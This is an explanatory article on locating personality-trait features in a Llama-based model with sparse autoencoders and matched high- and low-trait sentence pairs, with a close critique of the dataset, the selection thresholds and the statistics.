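# Finding personality-trait features in language models by comparing behaviours in the same situation

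## What is a personality-trait feature in a language model?

A personality-trait feature is a direction in a language model's internal activity that researchers have linked to a human personality trait, such as extraversion or neuroticism. An extraversion feature should take a high value when the model processes a sentence about someone who strikes up conversations with strangers. If researchers increase that value while the model writes, the text should become more outgoing. Research on these features draws on personality psychology, which supplies the traits and the ways of recognising them, and on interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks.

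One way to look for these features is to compare sentences that describe the same situation and differ only in how a person reacts to it. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, January 2026) introduced this method. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, July 2026) reworked it and tied it more closely to theories of human personality.

### The Big Five and their facets

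Psychologists often describe personality using five broad traits, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait is a scale with a high and a low end, called poles, and most people fall somewhere between them. The NEO-PI-R, a questionnaire by the psychologists Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, divides each trait into six narrower facets, thirty in all. The examples below are based on sentences from the July paper's dataset, and each illustrates the facet in italics.

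| Trait | Facets | Situation | High reaction | Low reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Fantasy, aesthetics, feelings, actions, *ideas*, values | Developing a new technology product | Enjoys brainstorming untried approaches | Keeps to proven methods |
| Conscientiousness | Competence, order, *dutifulness*, achievement striving, self-discipline, deliberation | The boss needs a project finished today | Organises the work to meet the deadline | Puts it off and shrugs at the urgency |
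| Extraversion | Warmth, gregariousness, assertiveness, *activity*, excitement seeking, positive emotions | A karaoke night with friends | Picks lively songs and pulls others in | Watches, and sings a few songs at leisure |
| Agreeableness | Trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty, *tender-mindedness* | Someone needs reassurance after a break-up | Comforts them warmly | Talks about the practical side |
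| Neuroticism | Anxiety, angry hostility, *depression*, self-consciousness, impulsiveness, vulnerability | Stuck in traffic on the way to an important meeting | Feels that nothing will ever go right | Stays positive and looks for a solution |

### Why psychologists look across situations

A single act is poor evidence of a trait. Someone who comforts a friend after a break-up may be tender-hearted, or they may feel obliged or want the friend to stop crying. Very different acts can also come from the same tendency.

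Gordon Allport, the American psychologist whose 1937 book helped to establish the study of personality, included this second point in his definition of a trait. The textbook chapter *Allport* quotes him as saying that a trait has "the capacity to render many stimuli functionally equivalent" and to guide equivalent forms of behaviour. A person with the trait therefore perceives different situations as alike and responds to them in ways that serve the same function. In the chapter's example, a paranoid man hears a threat in a neighbour's friendly hello, and he would presumably hear one in a compliment or an invitation too. In their July paper, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agreeable person, who may offer emotional reassurance in one situation and a cooperative compromise in another. The words and actions differ, but both responses are prosocial.

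Psychologists long disputed how much a trait explains. In 1968 Walter Mischel observed that questionnaire measures of personality rarely correlated above 0.20 to 0.30 with other kinds of measurement. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, replied that later writers had raised this upper limit to 0.40, and that correlations in this range are enough to correctly predict which of two outcomes will occur in 65 to 70 per cent of cases. He added that they are comparable to the effects of some of social psychology's best-known situational experiments.

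Funder proposed studying persons, situations and behaviours together, as a "personality triad". He rearranged Kurt Lewin's formula B = f(P, S), in which behaviour is a function of the person and the situation, to get two others. P = f(B, S) describes a person by what they do in different situations, and S = f(B, P) describes a situation by how different people behave in it, as one might describe a college by the kind of student who does well there. To isolate the person's contribution, a researcher has to average behaviour over many situations, so that the effects of individual situations cancel out.

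The average still gives only indirect evidence. Funder treats personality as a latent construct, which psychologists never observe directly but infer from its effects. In his view, the eventual test of whether they have understood someone's personality is whether they can predict what that person would do in new circumstances, such as halfway up Mount Everest or after winning a hundred million dollars in a lottery.

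The July paper applies the triad to language models. "Person" becomes an internal representation, "situation" a concrete scenario put to the model, and "behaviour" the model's performance on broader social tasks. The analogy is attractive because researchers can measure every number inside a model, which they cannot do with a human brain, but they still have to work out what those numbers represent.

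### The residual stream, and why single neurons mislead

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Zhang and colleagues used, the list has 4,096 entries and the vector passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and from information about earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. By the later layers, a token's vector can carry information about the whole sentence so far, and whatever one layer adds is available to all later layers.

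A single neuron, one of the computing units in a network, typically does not stand for one concept, as He, Shu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Llama Scope*. A researcher therefore can't expect to find one neuron for extraversion. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of activations, and represents more concepts than the space has dimensions.

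This is possible because a space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Concepts on nearly perpendicular directions interfere slightly, which does limited harm as long as few of them are present at once. However, most directions involve many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many directions, so one neuron may respond to apologies, French verbs and legal citations without representing any of them. He and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful framework and acknowledge that other researchers have found counterexamples.

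### How a sparse autoencoder separates the directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network, much smaller than the language model, that researchers train on the model's activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A feature is one entry in that dictionary. It has a fixed direction in the residual stream and an activation value that varies from token to token.

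The SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the activation vector x and computes a value for every feature:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so that a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder multiplies each feature's value by its direction and adds the results up to approximate the original vector:

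x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions. In the standard version, training adjusts all these weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the approximation. The second term penalizes feature activity by adding up all the feature values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

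A toy example with two dimensions and three features shows the trade-off. Let the feature directions be A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), with no decoder offset, and let the activation vector be x = (1.2, 1.8). If feature C has encoder weights of (0.6, 0.8) and an offset of −0.16, its value is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.16 = 2.0. If feature A has encoder weights of (1, 0) and an offset of −1.3, the result is 1.2 − 1.3 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero. Three possible ways of encoding x compare as follows.

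| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of values | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1.2, B = 1.8 | (1.2, 1.8) | 0 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| B = 0.2, C = 2.0 | (1.2, 1.8) | 0 | 2.2 | 0.22 | 2.20 |
| C = 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.24 | 2.04 |

With a light penalty, the exact encoding through B and C has the lowest loss. With a heavy penalty, dropping B and accepting a small error is better. The encoding through A and B, which copies the two coordinates, never has the lowest loss. Over many activation vectors, minimising the loss favours dictionaries that give a recurring direction its own entry. The loss has no term for meaning, so it is an empirical finding that the resulting features often correspond to recognisable concepts, and the correspondence is imperfect.

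The largest early demonstration was *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The SAEs miss the information in the remaining variance.

To train their *Llama Scope* SAEs, He and colleagues at Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes dropped the penalty on the sum of values and kept only the K strongest features for each token, setting the rest to zero. After training, they replaced this rule with a fixed threshold, chosen so that K features are active on average. Whether a feature is active then depends only on its own value. Compared with standard SAEs, the change cut the number of active features from about 150 to about 50 with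 no loss in reconstruction quality.

Both papers by Zhang and colleagues use a later set of SAEs from the same project, which the Fudan team trained for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. The set has an SAE for the residual stream at every layer, so Zhang and colleagues could search the whole network for personality features, whereas Templeton and colleagues had worked only at the middle of their model. Neuronpedia's *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K*, the public entry for layer 23, lists 32,768 features. At that size, the 32 layers have 1,048,576 features in total. The features also depend on the SAEs' training data, and the repository, OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill*, has three versions, one trained on general text, one on mathematical reasoning and one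 on equal parts of both.

Researchers can also use a feature's direction to steer the model. While the model is writing, they add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream at the feature's layer. A positive multiple pushes the activations along the direction, and a negative one pushes them the opposite way. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect ends when the researchers stop adding the direction.

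### Three things "trait feature" can mean

A researcher who reports a feature for agreeableness may be making one of three claims, which need different evidence: that the feature is active on text about agreeable behaviour, that it changes how agreeable the model's output is, or that it is part of a disposition of the model itself.

To check that a feature is active on trait-related text, researchers read the passages on which it is active. Templeton and colleagues did this for a feature they linked to the Golden Gate Bridge. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activations against a written scale. Almost all the strong activations occurred on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on references to other San Francisco landmarks. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature is active when its concept appears. This difficulty matters more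 for a trait than for a bridge, because a trait has no fixed vocabulary. A feature that is active only on words like "warm" and "gentle" could look like an agreeableness feature on many sentences, yet be inactive on a description of someone quietly giving way in an argument. By Allport's standard, it would have captured one way of expressing the trait rather than the underlying tendency.

Steering tests whether a feature changes the model's output, and Templeton and colleagues treated influence on behaviour as something to establish separately. This is necessary in practice because features with similar activation patterns can have very different effects when used for steering, and some have hardly any effect, as Zhang and colleagues report in both papers.

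Neither kind of evidence shows that the model has the trait. A model must somehow represent anxious characters to follow a novel about them, and must be able to produce their lines to write one, whatever its own answers are usually like. Templeton and colleagues make the same point about deception, distinguishing between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. A disposition in Allport's sense belongs to the individual. According to the online profile *Gordon Allport*, he replaced the word "trait" with "disposition" because too many readers took "trait" to mean something an observer perceives or a test measures. To show that a feature is part of a disposition, researchers would need to find that it influences the model's ordinary, unsteered answers across many kinds of situation, and use it to predict what the model does next.

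The July paper defines its "person" component as a representation that is active on trait-relevant expressions and that shifts the output along the trait when researchers intervene on it. This definition covers the first two claims, and the phrase "trait-like representations" suitably avoids overstating the last. In January, Zhang and colleagues listed as a limitation the long-standing debate over whether language models have personality or only simulate regularities in human language. Their experiments also cover only one model, whereas psychologists who call a person extraverted usually mean more extraverted than other people.

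## Why keep the situation fixed, and how are the sentence pairs made?

Outgoing and reserved people tend to be in different places, so a search for an extraversion feature can find a feature for the place instead. Suppose we count how often each feature is active in 500 sentences about outgoing people, like "At the party, I introduce myself to everyone", and in 500 about reserved people, like "At the library, I read alone in a corner". A feature for parties would be active in every sentence of the first set and none of the second, so it would separate the two sets at least as well as any feature for how people behave.

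Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with matched pairs, in which both sentences open with the same situation and only the reactions differ. In a matched version of the invented example, half the pairs are set at a party and half in a library, and each pair has one outgoing and one reserved reaction. The table compares the two designs using made-up counts. The frequency difference is the number of high-pole sentences that activate a feature minus the number of low-pole sentences that do.

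| Feature for | Unmatched: high / low | Frequency difference | Matched: high / low | Frequency difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 500 / 0 | 500 | 250 / 250 | 0 |
| Libraries | 0 / 500 | −500 | 250 / 250 | 0 |
| Approaching people | 350 / 40 | 310 | 350 / 40 | 310 |

Matching removes the two topic features and leaves the feature for approaching people, the only one of the three that concerns the reaction.

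For the shared opening, the cancellation is exact. A token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if two sentences begin with the same words, every feature has the same values on those words in both. Zhang and colleagues count a feature as active in a sentence if it is active on at least one token, so a feature that is active anywhere in the shared opening adds one to both counts. A pair affects the result only if the feature is active in one sentence and inactive in the other:

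frequency difference = (pairs active in the high sentence only) − (pairs active in the low sentence only)

Suppose a feature is active in both sentences of 180 pairs, only in the high sentence of 150, only in the low sentence of 20, and in neither sentence of the remaining 150. It is then active in 330 high sentences and 200 low ones. The difference is 130, which is also 150 − 20.

The same arithmetic can also hide a relevant feature. If a feature for sympathy is already active on an opening about someone who needs comfort, it counts for both sentences in the pair, however cold the low-trait reaction is. Matching therefore reduces false finds but also misses some real ones.

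Keeping the situation fixed also leaves out part of personality. Saucier, Bel-Bahar and Fernandez (2007) point to research on how people choose surroundings that fit their dispositions. An extravert goes to more parties, for example, but comparing behaviours at the same party can't show this. Saucier et al. also argue that a trait should generalise across a representative range of situations. A single pair set at a party might lead to a feature for shaking hands, so researchers need pairs from many situations.

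### Where the situations come from

Zhang and colleagues took their situations from a dataset based on the Riverside Situational Q-Sort, a tool for describing situations. Funder's research group, the Riverside Accuracy Project, uses it alongside similar tools for persons and behaviours, the other two parts of his triad. In a Q-sort for persons, according to W. W. Norton's *The Many-Trait Approach*, raters sort statements into nine categories, from highly uncharacteristic of the person to highly characteristic. They must put a fixed number in each category, so they cannot call everything characteristic.

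The statements in the situational version describe what a situation contains or might bring out. The 81 statements in the Riverside Accuracy Project's older *Riverside Situational Q-sort Version 2.0* include "P is counted on to do something", "Situation is playful" and "Context is potentially anxiety-inducing", where P is the person in the situation. Version 4.0 has 90 statements, which the group worded to make translation and comparison between cultures easier.

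Neuman and Cohen (2023) explain in *A Dataset of 10,000 Situations for Research in Computational Social Sciences* that the tool corresponds to an existing Q-sort with 100 descriptions of personality. For each description, the tool's designer tried to find an aspect of the context that might lead to similar behaviour. The list therefore favours situations in which personality is likely to show and is not a neutral sample of daily life. This helps a search for contrasting reactions, but it does not show how the same features behave in situations where personality matters less.

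To train software to recognise kinds of situation in text, Neuman and Cohen wanted far more material than 90 short statements. They added five statements about prestige and five about dominance, for a total of 100, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write 100 example situations for each. They do not claim that the resulting 10,000 situations suit all cultures.

Two students with a year's experience in text analysis checked 500 of the examples, five for each statement. One accepted 97.6 per cent as fitting the statement and the other accepted 95 per cent, but their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.242. The published figures imply that one student rejected 12 examples and the other 25, with only five rejected by both. Kappa was low because the students mostly disagreed about which examples were bad, even though each found few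 bad ones.

In the original tool, raters apply every statement to every situation, so a karaoke night could be rated playful, sociable and slightly threatening at once. Neuman and Cohen turned each statement into a category with its own examples, and Zhang and colleagues then assigned one facet to each category they kept. This makes the data much easier to organise, but most real situations can bring out several traits.

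### How 100 categories became 2,500 pairs

Zhang and colleagues first had a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, read each of the 100 categories with its examples and name the Big Five traits relevant to it, if any. Three psychology experts then independently reviewed the categories for each trait. For each category, they chose the facet it illustrated best, or "None of the above", and gave a one-sentence reason. Their guidelines described a good situation as one that naturally forces a choice between what a high scorer and a low scorer would do. The researchers kept a category if at least two experts chose the same facet.

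| Trait | Categories the language model found suitable | Experts' agreement on the facet (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 19 | 0.93 |
| Conscientiousness | 50 | 0.61 |
| Extraversion | 33 | 0.82 |
| Agreeableness | 38 | 0.60 |
| Neuroticism | 38 | 0.78 |

If the experts had used the six facets equally often, two experts labelling at random would agree one time in six. A kappa of 0.60 would then mean that two experts agreed in about 67 per cent of comparisons, and a kappa of 0.93 that they agreed in about 94 per cent. The lower figures are respectable, given that facets such as altruism and tender-mindedness overlap. Still, disagreement in a third of the comparisons on agreeableness suggests that the facet labels are less certain for that trait than for openness.

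Qwen then turned each remaining category into specific scenarios and wrote the reactions. For each pair, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen the situation, the trait and facet, and a description of both. They told it to write two concise sentences, each with two clauses. The first clause describes the situation and is the same in both sentences. The second clause is a first-person reaction, high on the facet in one sentence and low in the other. In the example they gave Qwen, someone faces a presentation to a new team and is overwhelmed with worry in one sentence and composed and confident in the other.

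Written out in their notation, C is the set of 100 categories and C_t is the subset that passes the filter and the expert vote for trait t. Each category s in C_t yields a set of K_s pairs:

X_s = {(x₁⁺, x₁⁻), (x₂⁺, x₂⁻), …}

Here x⁺ is the high sentence and x⁻ the low one. Zhang and colleagues pooled these sets for each trait and drew 500 pairs, spread evenly over the trait's six facets (about 83 per facet), for a total of 2,500 pairs across the five traits. Without the even spread, a trait like extraversion could be represented mostly by sentences about lively social events, with few about assertiveness.

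The experts judged the categories before Qwen wrote the reactions, so their agreement is evidence that a category suits a facet, but not that Qwen's sentences express the facet well. Zhang and colleagues describe no human review of the finished pairs.

### Two pairs read closely

One extraversion pair uses the situation "Going to a karaoke night and having fun singing with friends". The high-extraversion reaction is "I energize the room by choosing upbeat songs and encouraging others to join", and the low-extraversion reaction is "I observe performances and sing a few songs at my own leisure".

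The matching controls well for topic here, because features for karaoke, singing, friends or having fun are likely to be active in the shared opening and, if so, cancel. The low reaction is also pleasant, so the contrast isn't simply between enjoying the party and hating it. The two sentences differ mostly in energy and initiative, as the activity facet requires. But in the high reaction the speaker also leads other people, which is closer to assertiveness or gregariousness, and only that reaction mentions other people after the shared opening. A feature for addressing a group could therefore separate the two sentences without representing energy at all. Extraverts do address groups, so it isn't obvious whether to call this a confound or part of the trait.

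The agreeableness pair about a break-up has a clearer flaw. In both sentences, someone may need reassurance that they will find love again. The high sentence continues "so I offer warm, empathetic support, comforting them with kindness and hope", while the low one continues "but I focus on the practical realities, preferring logic over emotional comfort".

The words "so" and "but" appear because the opening creates an expectation, which the kind reaction fulfils and the detached reaction goes against. The words themselves don't express agreeableness. Other agreeableness situations, in which someone needs help or wants cooperation, could easily create similar expectations. If Qwen often joined the clauses this way, a contrast feature that is active on "but" and similar words would be active more often in the low sentences and would look like a feature for low agreeableness. Zhang and colleagues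 also paraphrased all the pairs to check the influence of wording, but the paraphrase they print for this pair keeps both "so" and "but".

The choice of connecting word depends on the situation as well as the trait. When someone is stuck in traffic on the way to an important meeting, despair is expected, so "but" would more naturally introduce the calm reaction. In the presentation example, the opening phrase needs no connecting word. The size of the problem therefore depends on how many of the 500 pairs for each trait use a connecting word, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

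### What else separates the two poles

The two sentences in the break-up pair have the same opening, but the reactions that follow share no word except "I". Zhang and colleagues therefore overstated the similarity when they introduced the method in January and described the two sentences in a pair as having the same background meaning and the same grammatical structure.

Their instructions to Qwen may be part of the reason. In a small side study on individualism and collectivism, they generated 20 scenarios for each of 16 statements from a published questionnaire, which gave 320 pairs. For these pairs, they told the model to keep the wording, length, formality and perspective of the two reactions similar. Their instructions for the Big Five pairs don't require this. Length matters because a longer sentence gives every feature more tokens on which to become active. In the five Big Five pairs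 they print, the two reactions never differ in length by more than one word. This is reassuring, but five selected examples can't show that the other 2,495 are as closely matched.

Desirability is harder to control. In the conscientiousness example, almost any employer would prefer the person who meets the boss's deadline to the one who puts the work off. For neuroticism, the low reaction is preferable because it is constructive and the high one is hopeless. A feature that only separated favourable self-descriptions from unfavourable ones could therefore be mistaken for a feature for either conscientiousness or emotional stability.

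Some of this may be unavoidable, since people generally value reliability and calm. But the low reaction need not be a failing. The person who sings a few songs at leisure on karaoke night is good company, and the technology worker who prefers proven methods may well be right. In a less loaded conscientiousness pair, the second person could finish the essential part today and leave the polishing for tomorrow. Zhang and colleagues report the counts of each selected feature only on the pairs for its own trait. Researchers could also count each feature on the pairs for all five traits. A general feature for favourable descriptions would show a positive frequency difference for conscientiousness and a negative one for neuroticism.

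Another asymmetry makes features harder to find, because Qwen often wrote the low reaction by mentioning the high one and rejecting it. The person in the break-up pair prefers logic "over emotional comfort", the calm driver avoids "succumbing to discouragement", and the cautious technology worker avoids "abstract or hypothetical debates". A feature that is active on words for comfort or discouragement may then be active in both sentences, which lowers its frequency difference. A feature tied to a few trait words is therefore less likely to be mistaken for a trait feature, but a low sentence can also contain a good deal of high-trait language.

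GPT-3.5 wrote the example situations, but Qwen wrote every reaction, so recurring phrases in Qwen's writing could also bias the comparison. Some are visible even in the five published examples, where the low reactions for agreeableness and neuroticism both have the speaker "focus on" something "practical" (realities in one, solutions in the other). If Qwen used such phrases at the same pole of a trait across many situations, averaging over situations would not remove them. A feature for practicality could then appear to represent low agreeableness or low neuroticism.

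The pairs reflect how a language model portrays high and low scorers. This portrayal may match what psychologists know about people, or it may be simplified, with extraverts always energetic and agreeable people always gentle. Reactions written by people with known questionnaire scores would be a stronger test, and some other searches for personality features start from people's own status updates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their material is in English. The Q-sort already exists in Arabic, Chinese, Danish and several other languages, so researchers could build pairs in another language from the same kinds of situation and see whether they lead to the same features.

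### How many situations the 500 pairs represent

The data are less varied than the number of pairs per trait suggests. The language model selected 19 to 50 categories per trait before the experts voted. Neither paper reports how many categories remained after the vote, so we can only set limits on that number.

The number of categories before the vote is the maximum for each trait. The minimum is six, because Zhang and colleagues drew pairs from all six facets and each category belongs to only one facet. The openness pairs therefore come from between 6 and 19 categories, with an average of between 26 and 83 pairs per category. The conscientiousness pairs come from between 6 and 50 categories, with an average of between 10 and 83 pairs per category.

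Other details suggest that the true numbers are well below the maximum. The language model's selections add up to 178, so it must have assigned many of the 100 categories to more than one trait. But both papers describe each selected situation as belonging to a unique combination of trait and facet. Taken literally, this means no category can be used for two traits, which leaves at most 100 categories, or 20 per trait on average.

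Zhang and colleagues wrote 30 open-ended questions for their later steering tests, one for each facet, which offers another clue to how many situation categories remained. In January, they explained this number by saying that each situation corresponds to one facet, which could mean that only 30 categories remained, six for each trait. In July, they wrote that they had picked one valid situation per facet at random, which suggests that at least some facets had several. The July wording is more specific and probably the better guide, but it doesn't give the number of categories.

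A category can contain many different scenarios. A category of enjoyable situations might include both a karaoke night and a board-game evening, and the reactions to them would differ in detail. But reactions within a category are still likely to resemble each other, so the 500 pairs are not 500 independent pieces of evidence. For openness, the pairs for the aesthetics facet probably come from one or a few categories about art and music, where an open person is moved and a less open person is not. Features for art as a topic would largely cancel, but a feature for enjoying art would not. It could contribute up to 83 to the frequency difference without being active in any other kind of situation.

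Statisticians estimate the loss of information from such grouping with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. If ρ were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the 500 openness pairs would carry as much information as about 82 independent pairs with 19 categories, or about 29 with six.

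A feature with a large frequency difference in this data might have a much smaller one if a few categories had been different. Researchers with the full dataset could test this by leaving out one category at a time and recomputing the differences. A feature for the whole trait should keep most of its difference whichever category they leave out.

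## How are candidate features picked out of the activations?

The matched pairs for each trait give 500 high sentences and 500 low ones. Zhang and colleagues use them to narrow about a million features down to a list short enough to test by steering. These features are only candidates, because at this stage the researchers know only that each is active more often in one set of sentences than in the other.

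For each trait, the search has five steps:

1. Run every sentence through the language model and record the residual stream at each token and each layer.
2. Encode each recorded vector with the SAE for its layer, which gives a value for every feature at every token.
3. For each feature, take the highest value it reaches on any token in the sentence. This step is max-pooling.
4. Count the high sentences in which that maximum is above zero, then count the low ones.
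5. Keep the feature if the two counts differ by at least 80 and if it is active in at least 20 per cent of the sentences at one of the poles.

If N_high and N_low are the two counts, a feature becomes a candidate when

|N_high − N_low| ≥ 80 and max(N_high, N_low) / 500 ≥ 0.2

The first condition ignores the sign of the difference, so a feature for calmness, which is active mostly in the low-neuroticism sentences, can also be a neuroticism candidate.

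### Two features worked through

Zhang and colleagues eventually chose feature 8233 at layer 7 for conscientiousness. It is active in 347 high sentences and 31 low ones, so its frequency difference is 347 − 31 = 316, almost four times the threshold. Its activation rate at the high pole is 347 / 500 = 0.694, which also passes easily.

The openness feature, number 4344 at layer 6, separates the poles much less cleanly. It is active in 234 high sentences and 102 low ones, for a difference of 132 and a rate of 0.468. It passes both tests even though one low sentence in five activates it.

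One way to judge these numbers is to guess which pole a sentence came from using a single feature, answering "high" when it is active and "low" otherwise. The percentage of correct guesses is 50 plus a tenth of the frequency difference, so a feature exactly at the threshold of 80 would be right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The table gives the figures for all five chosen features.

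| Trait | Layer, feature | High | Low | Difference | Correct guesses | Fewest facets that could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9, 525 | 202 | 45 | 157 | 65.7% | 2 |
| Conscientiousness | 7, 8233 | 347 | 31 | 316 | 81.6% | 4 |
| Extraversion | 13, 27392 | 429 | 110 | 319 | 81.9% | 4 |
| Neuroticism | 12, 22254 | 322 | 48 | 274 | 77.4% | 4 |
| Openness | 6, 4344 | 234 | 102 | 132 | 63.2% | 2 |

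The pairs are spread evenly over the facets, so each facet can add at most about 83 to the difference, which gives the last column. The conscientiousness feature must separate the poles in at least four of the trait's six facets, whereas two facets could account for the whole openness difference. Zhang and colleagues do not report the counts for each facet, which would show how many facets each feature separates.

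Some other features have larger differences than these. Zhang and colleagues describe another openness feature, at layer 9, that is active in 97.6 per cent of high sentences and 18.2 per cent of low ones. Its difference is 397, three times that of the feature they chose. They use the search only to select features for the steering tests, and base their final choice on those tests.

### What the thresholds require

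Zhang and colleagues say they set the two thresholds to keep features that distinguish the poles across several facets. The thresholds only partly achieve this. Any feature with a difference of at least 80 is active in at least 80 sentences at one pole, so the second threshold, 100 sentences, removes only features whose higher count is between 80 and 99. These do include features confined to a single facet. For example, a feature active in all 83 high sentences about art and nowhere else has a difference of 83, so it passes the first threshold but not the second.

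A feature could still pass with almost no evidence from other facets. If the art feature were also active in 17 high and 17 low sentences on other subjects, its counts would be 100 and 17, and it would become a candidate even though the difference of 83 came entirely from art.

The exact cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. In the small January study on individualism and collectivism, Zhang and colleagues required a difference of 64 among 320 pairs (20 per cent), whereas 80 among 500 is 16 per cent. The January paper defines the frequency difference as a difference between rates, but its threshold of 80 makes sense only for a difference between counts, which is what the July paper uses.

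### Could chance produce a difference of 80?

With about a million features to search, some will differ between the poles by luck. To see how many might reach 80, suppose that a feature has nothing to do with the trait and is active in any sentence with probability p, independently of all the others. Each count then has a variance of 500p(1 − p), and the variance of the difference is twice that:

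standard deviation = √(1000 p(1 − p))

The standard deviation is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals √250, or about 15.8. A difference of 80 is then about five standard deviations from zero, and a difference at least that large in either direction has a probability of roughly one in two million. Even if all 1,048,576 features were active in half the sentences, we would expect about half a false candidate per trait.

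Real features are active far less often. The original Llama Scope SAEs, trained by He and colleagues, had about 50 features active per token. If the later SAEs are similar, a sentence of 30 tokens can activate at most 1,500 of a layer's 32,768 features, or less than 5 per cent. For a feature with p = 0.05, the standard deviation is 6.9, and a difference of 80 is practically impossible by chance. A bigger dictionary would not change the conclusion much. Llama Scope also includes SAEs with 128K features per layer for the original Llama model, and at that size the worst case would rise from half a false candidate to about two.

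Zhang and colleagues do not report how many features passed for each trait, but they used 723 candidates in one check of their judging procedure. This kind of luck could account for at most two or three of those candidates across the five traits.

Confounding, for example by connecting words, is a much larger worry. If 250 of the low agreeableness sentences used "but" and none of the high ones did, a feature active on "but" 80% of the time would be active in 200 low sentences and no high ones. No significance test would rule it out, because the difference is real and would appear again in any new set of pairs written the same way. Adding more pairs like these would only make the result look more certain.

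### What grouping by situation does to the calculation

The calculation also assumed that the sentences were independent, but pairs from the same situation category are not. A feature unrelated to the trait as a whole may favour the same pole in dozens of these pairs.

The design effect from the previous section roughly shows the consequences. The table again uses an illustrative correlation of 0.2 within categories, and a feature that is active in half the sentences. The numbers of categories are the limits for each trait.

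| Assumption | Standard deviation | Threshold of 80, in standard deviations | Chosen feature's difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, independent pairs | 15.8 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| Openness, 19 categories | 38.9 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Openness, 6 categories | 66.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Conscientiousness, independent pairs | 15.8 | 5.1 | 20.0 |
| Conscientiousness, 50 categories | 26.5 | 3.0 | 11.9 |
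| Conscientiousness, 6 categories | 66.1 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

With 19 openness categories, a feature of this kind would reach the threshold by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Even if only one feature in a hundred were that active, this would produce around 400 false candidates for the trait. These features really do separate the 500 pairs, but the separation depends on which categories the dataset happens to contain. With other categories, the difference might vanish or change direction.

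The real correlation will vary between features and may often be far below 0.2. The normal distribution is also a crude approximation with only six groups. Even so, the comparison suggests that the conscientiousness feature would probably still be picked out if the categories changed, while the counts alone are weak evidence that the openness feature concerns openness in general.

Researchers with the dataset could avoid these assumptions with a permutation test. They would pick some categories at random, swap the labels "high" and "low" on every pair in them, recount all the features and note the largest difference. Repeating this many times would show how large a difference the search finds when the labels carry no consistent information. The number of categories matters more than the number of pairs, because it limits how many distinct ways the labels can be swapped. Ignoring the overall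 sign, there are 262,144 ways with 19 categories but only 32 with six. With six, no feature could reach a probability below about 3 per cent, which is far too weak for a search through a million features.

### What max-pooling and counting leave out

Max-pooling keeps only a feature's highest value in each sentence, and counting then records only whether the feature was active. A brief activation therefore counts in full. The conscientiousness feature, for example, is typically active on a single token in each sentence that activates it, usually the closing full stop. Averaging over 30 tokens would shrink its value to a thirtieth.

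However, the count doesn't reflect how strongly a feature is active or on how many tokens. In this invented example, each sentence begins with two shared tokens, followed by three tokens of reaction.

| Feature | Values in the high sentence | Values in the low sentence | Counts, high / low | Averages, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 / 0 | 1.2 / 0 |
| B | 0.5, 0, 4, 5, 3 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 / 1 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

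Feature B responds strongly to the high reaction, but the count doesn't reflect this because the feature also responds faintly to the shared opening. Taking the maximum only over the tokens after the two sentences diverge would prevent this.

Counting activations discards their strength, some of which could be informative. For an extraversion feature at layer 14, Zhang and colleagues give activation rates of 93.4 and 25.8 per cent, a ratio of 3.6, but mean activations of 4.565 and 0.616, a ratio of 7.4. The high sentences activate the feature more strongly as well as more often, and the count captures only how often. But counting stops a few extreme values from dominating the result. It would also exclude very weak activations if the later SAEs keep the fixed threshold that He and colleagues used, because the threshold sets those activations to zero.

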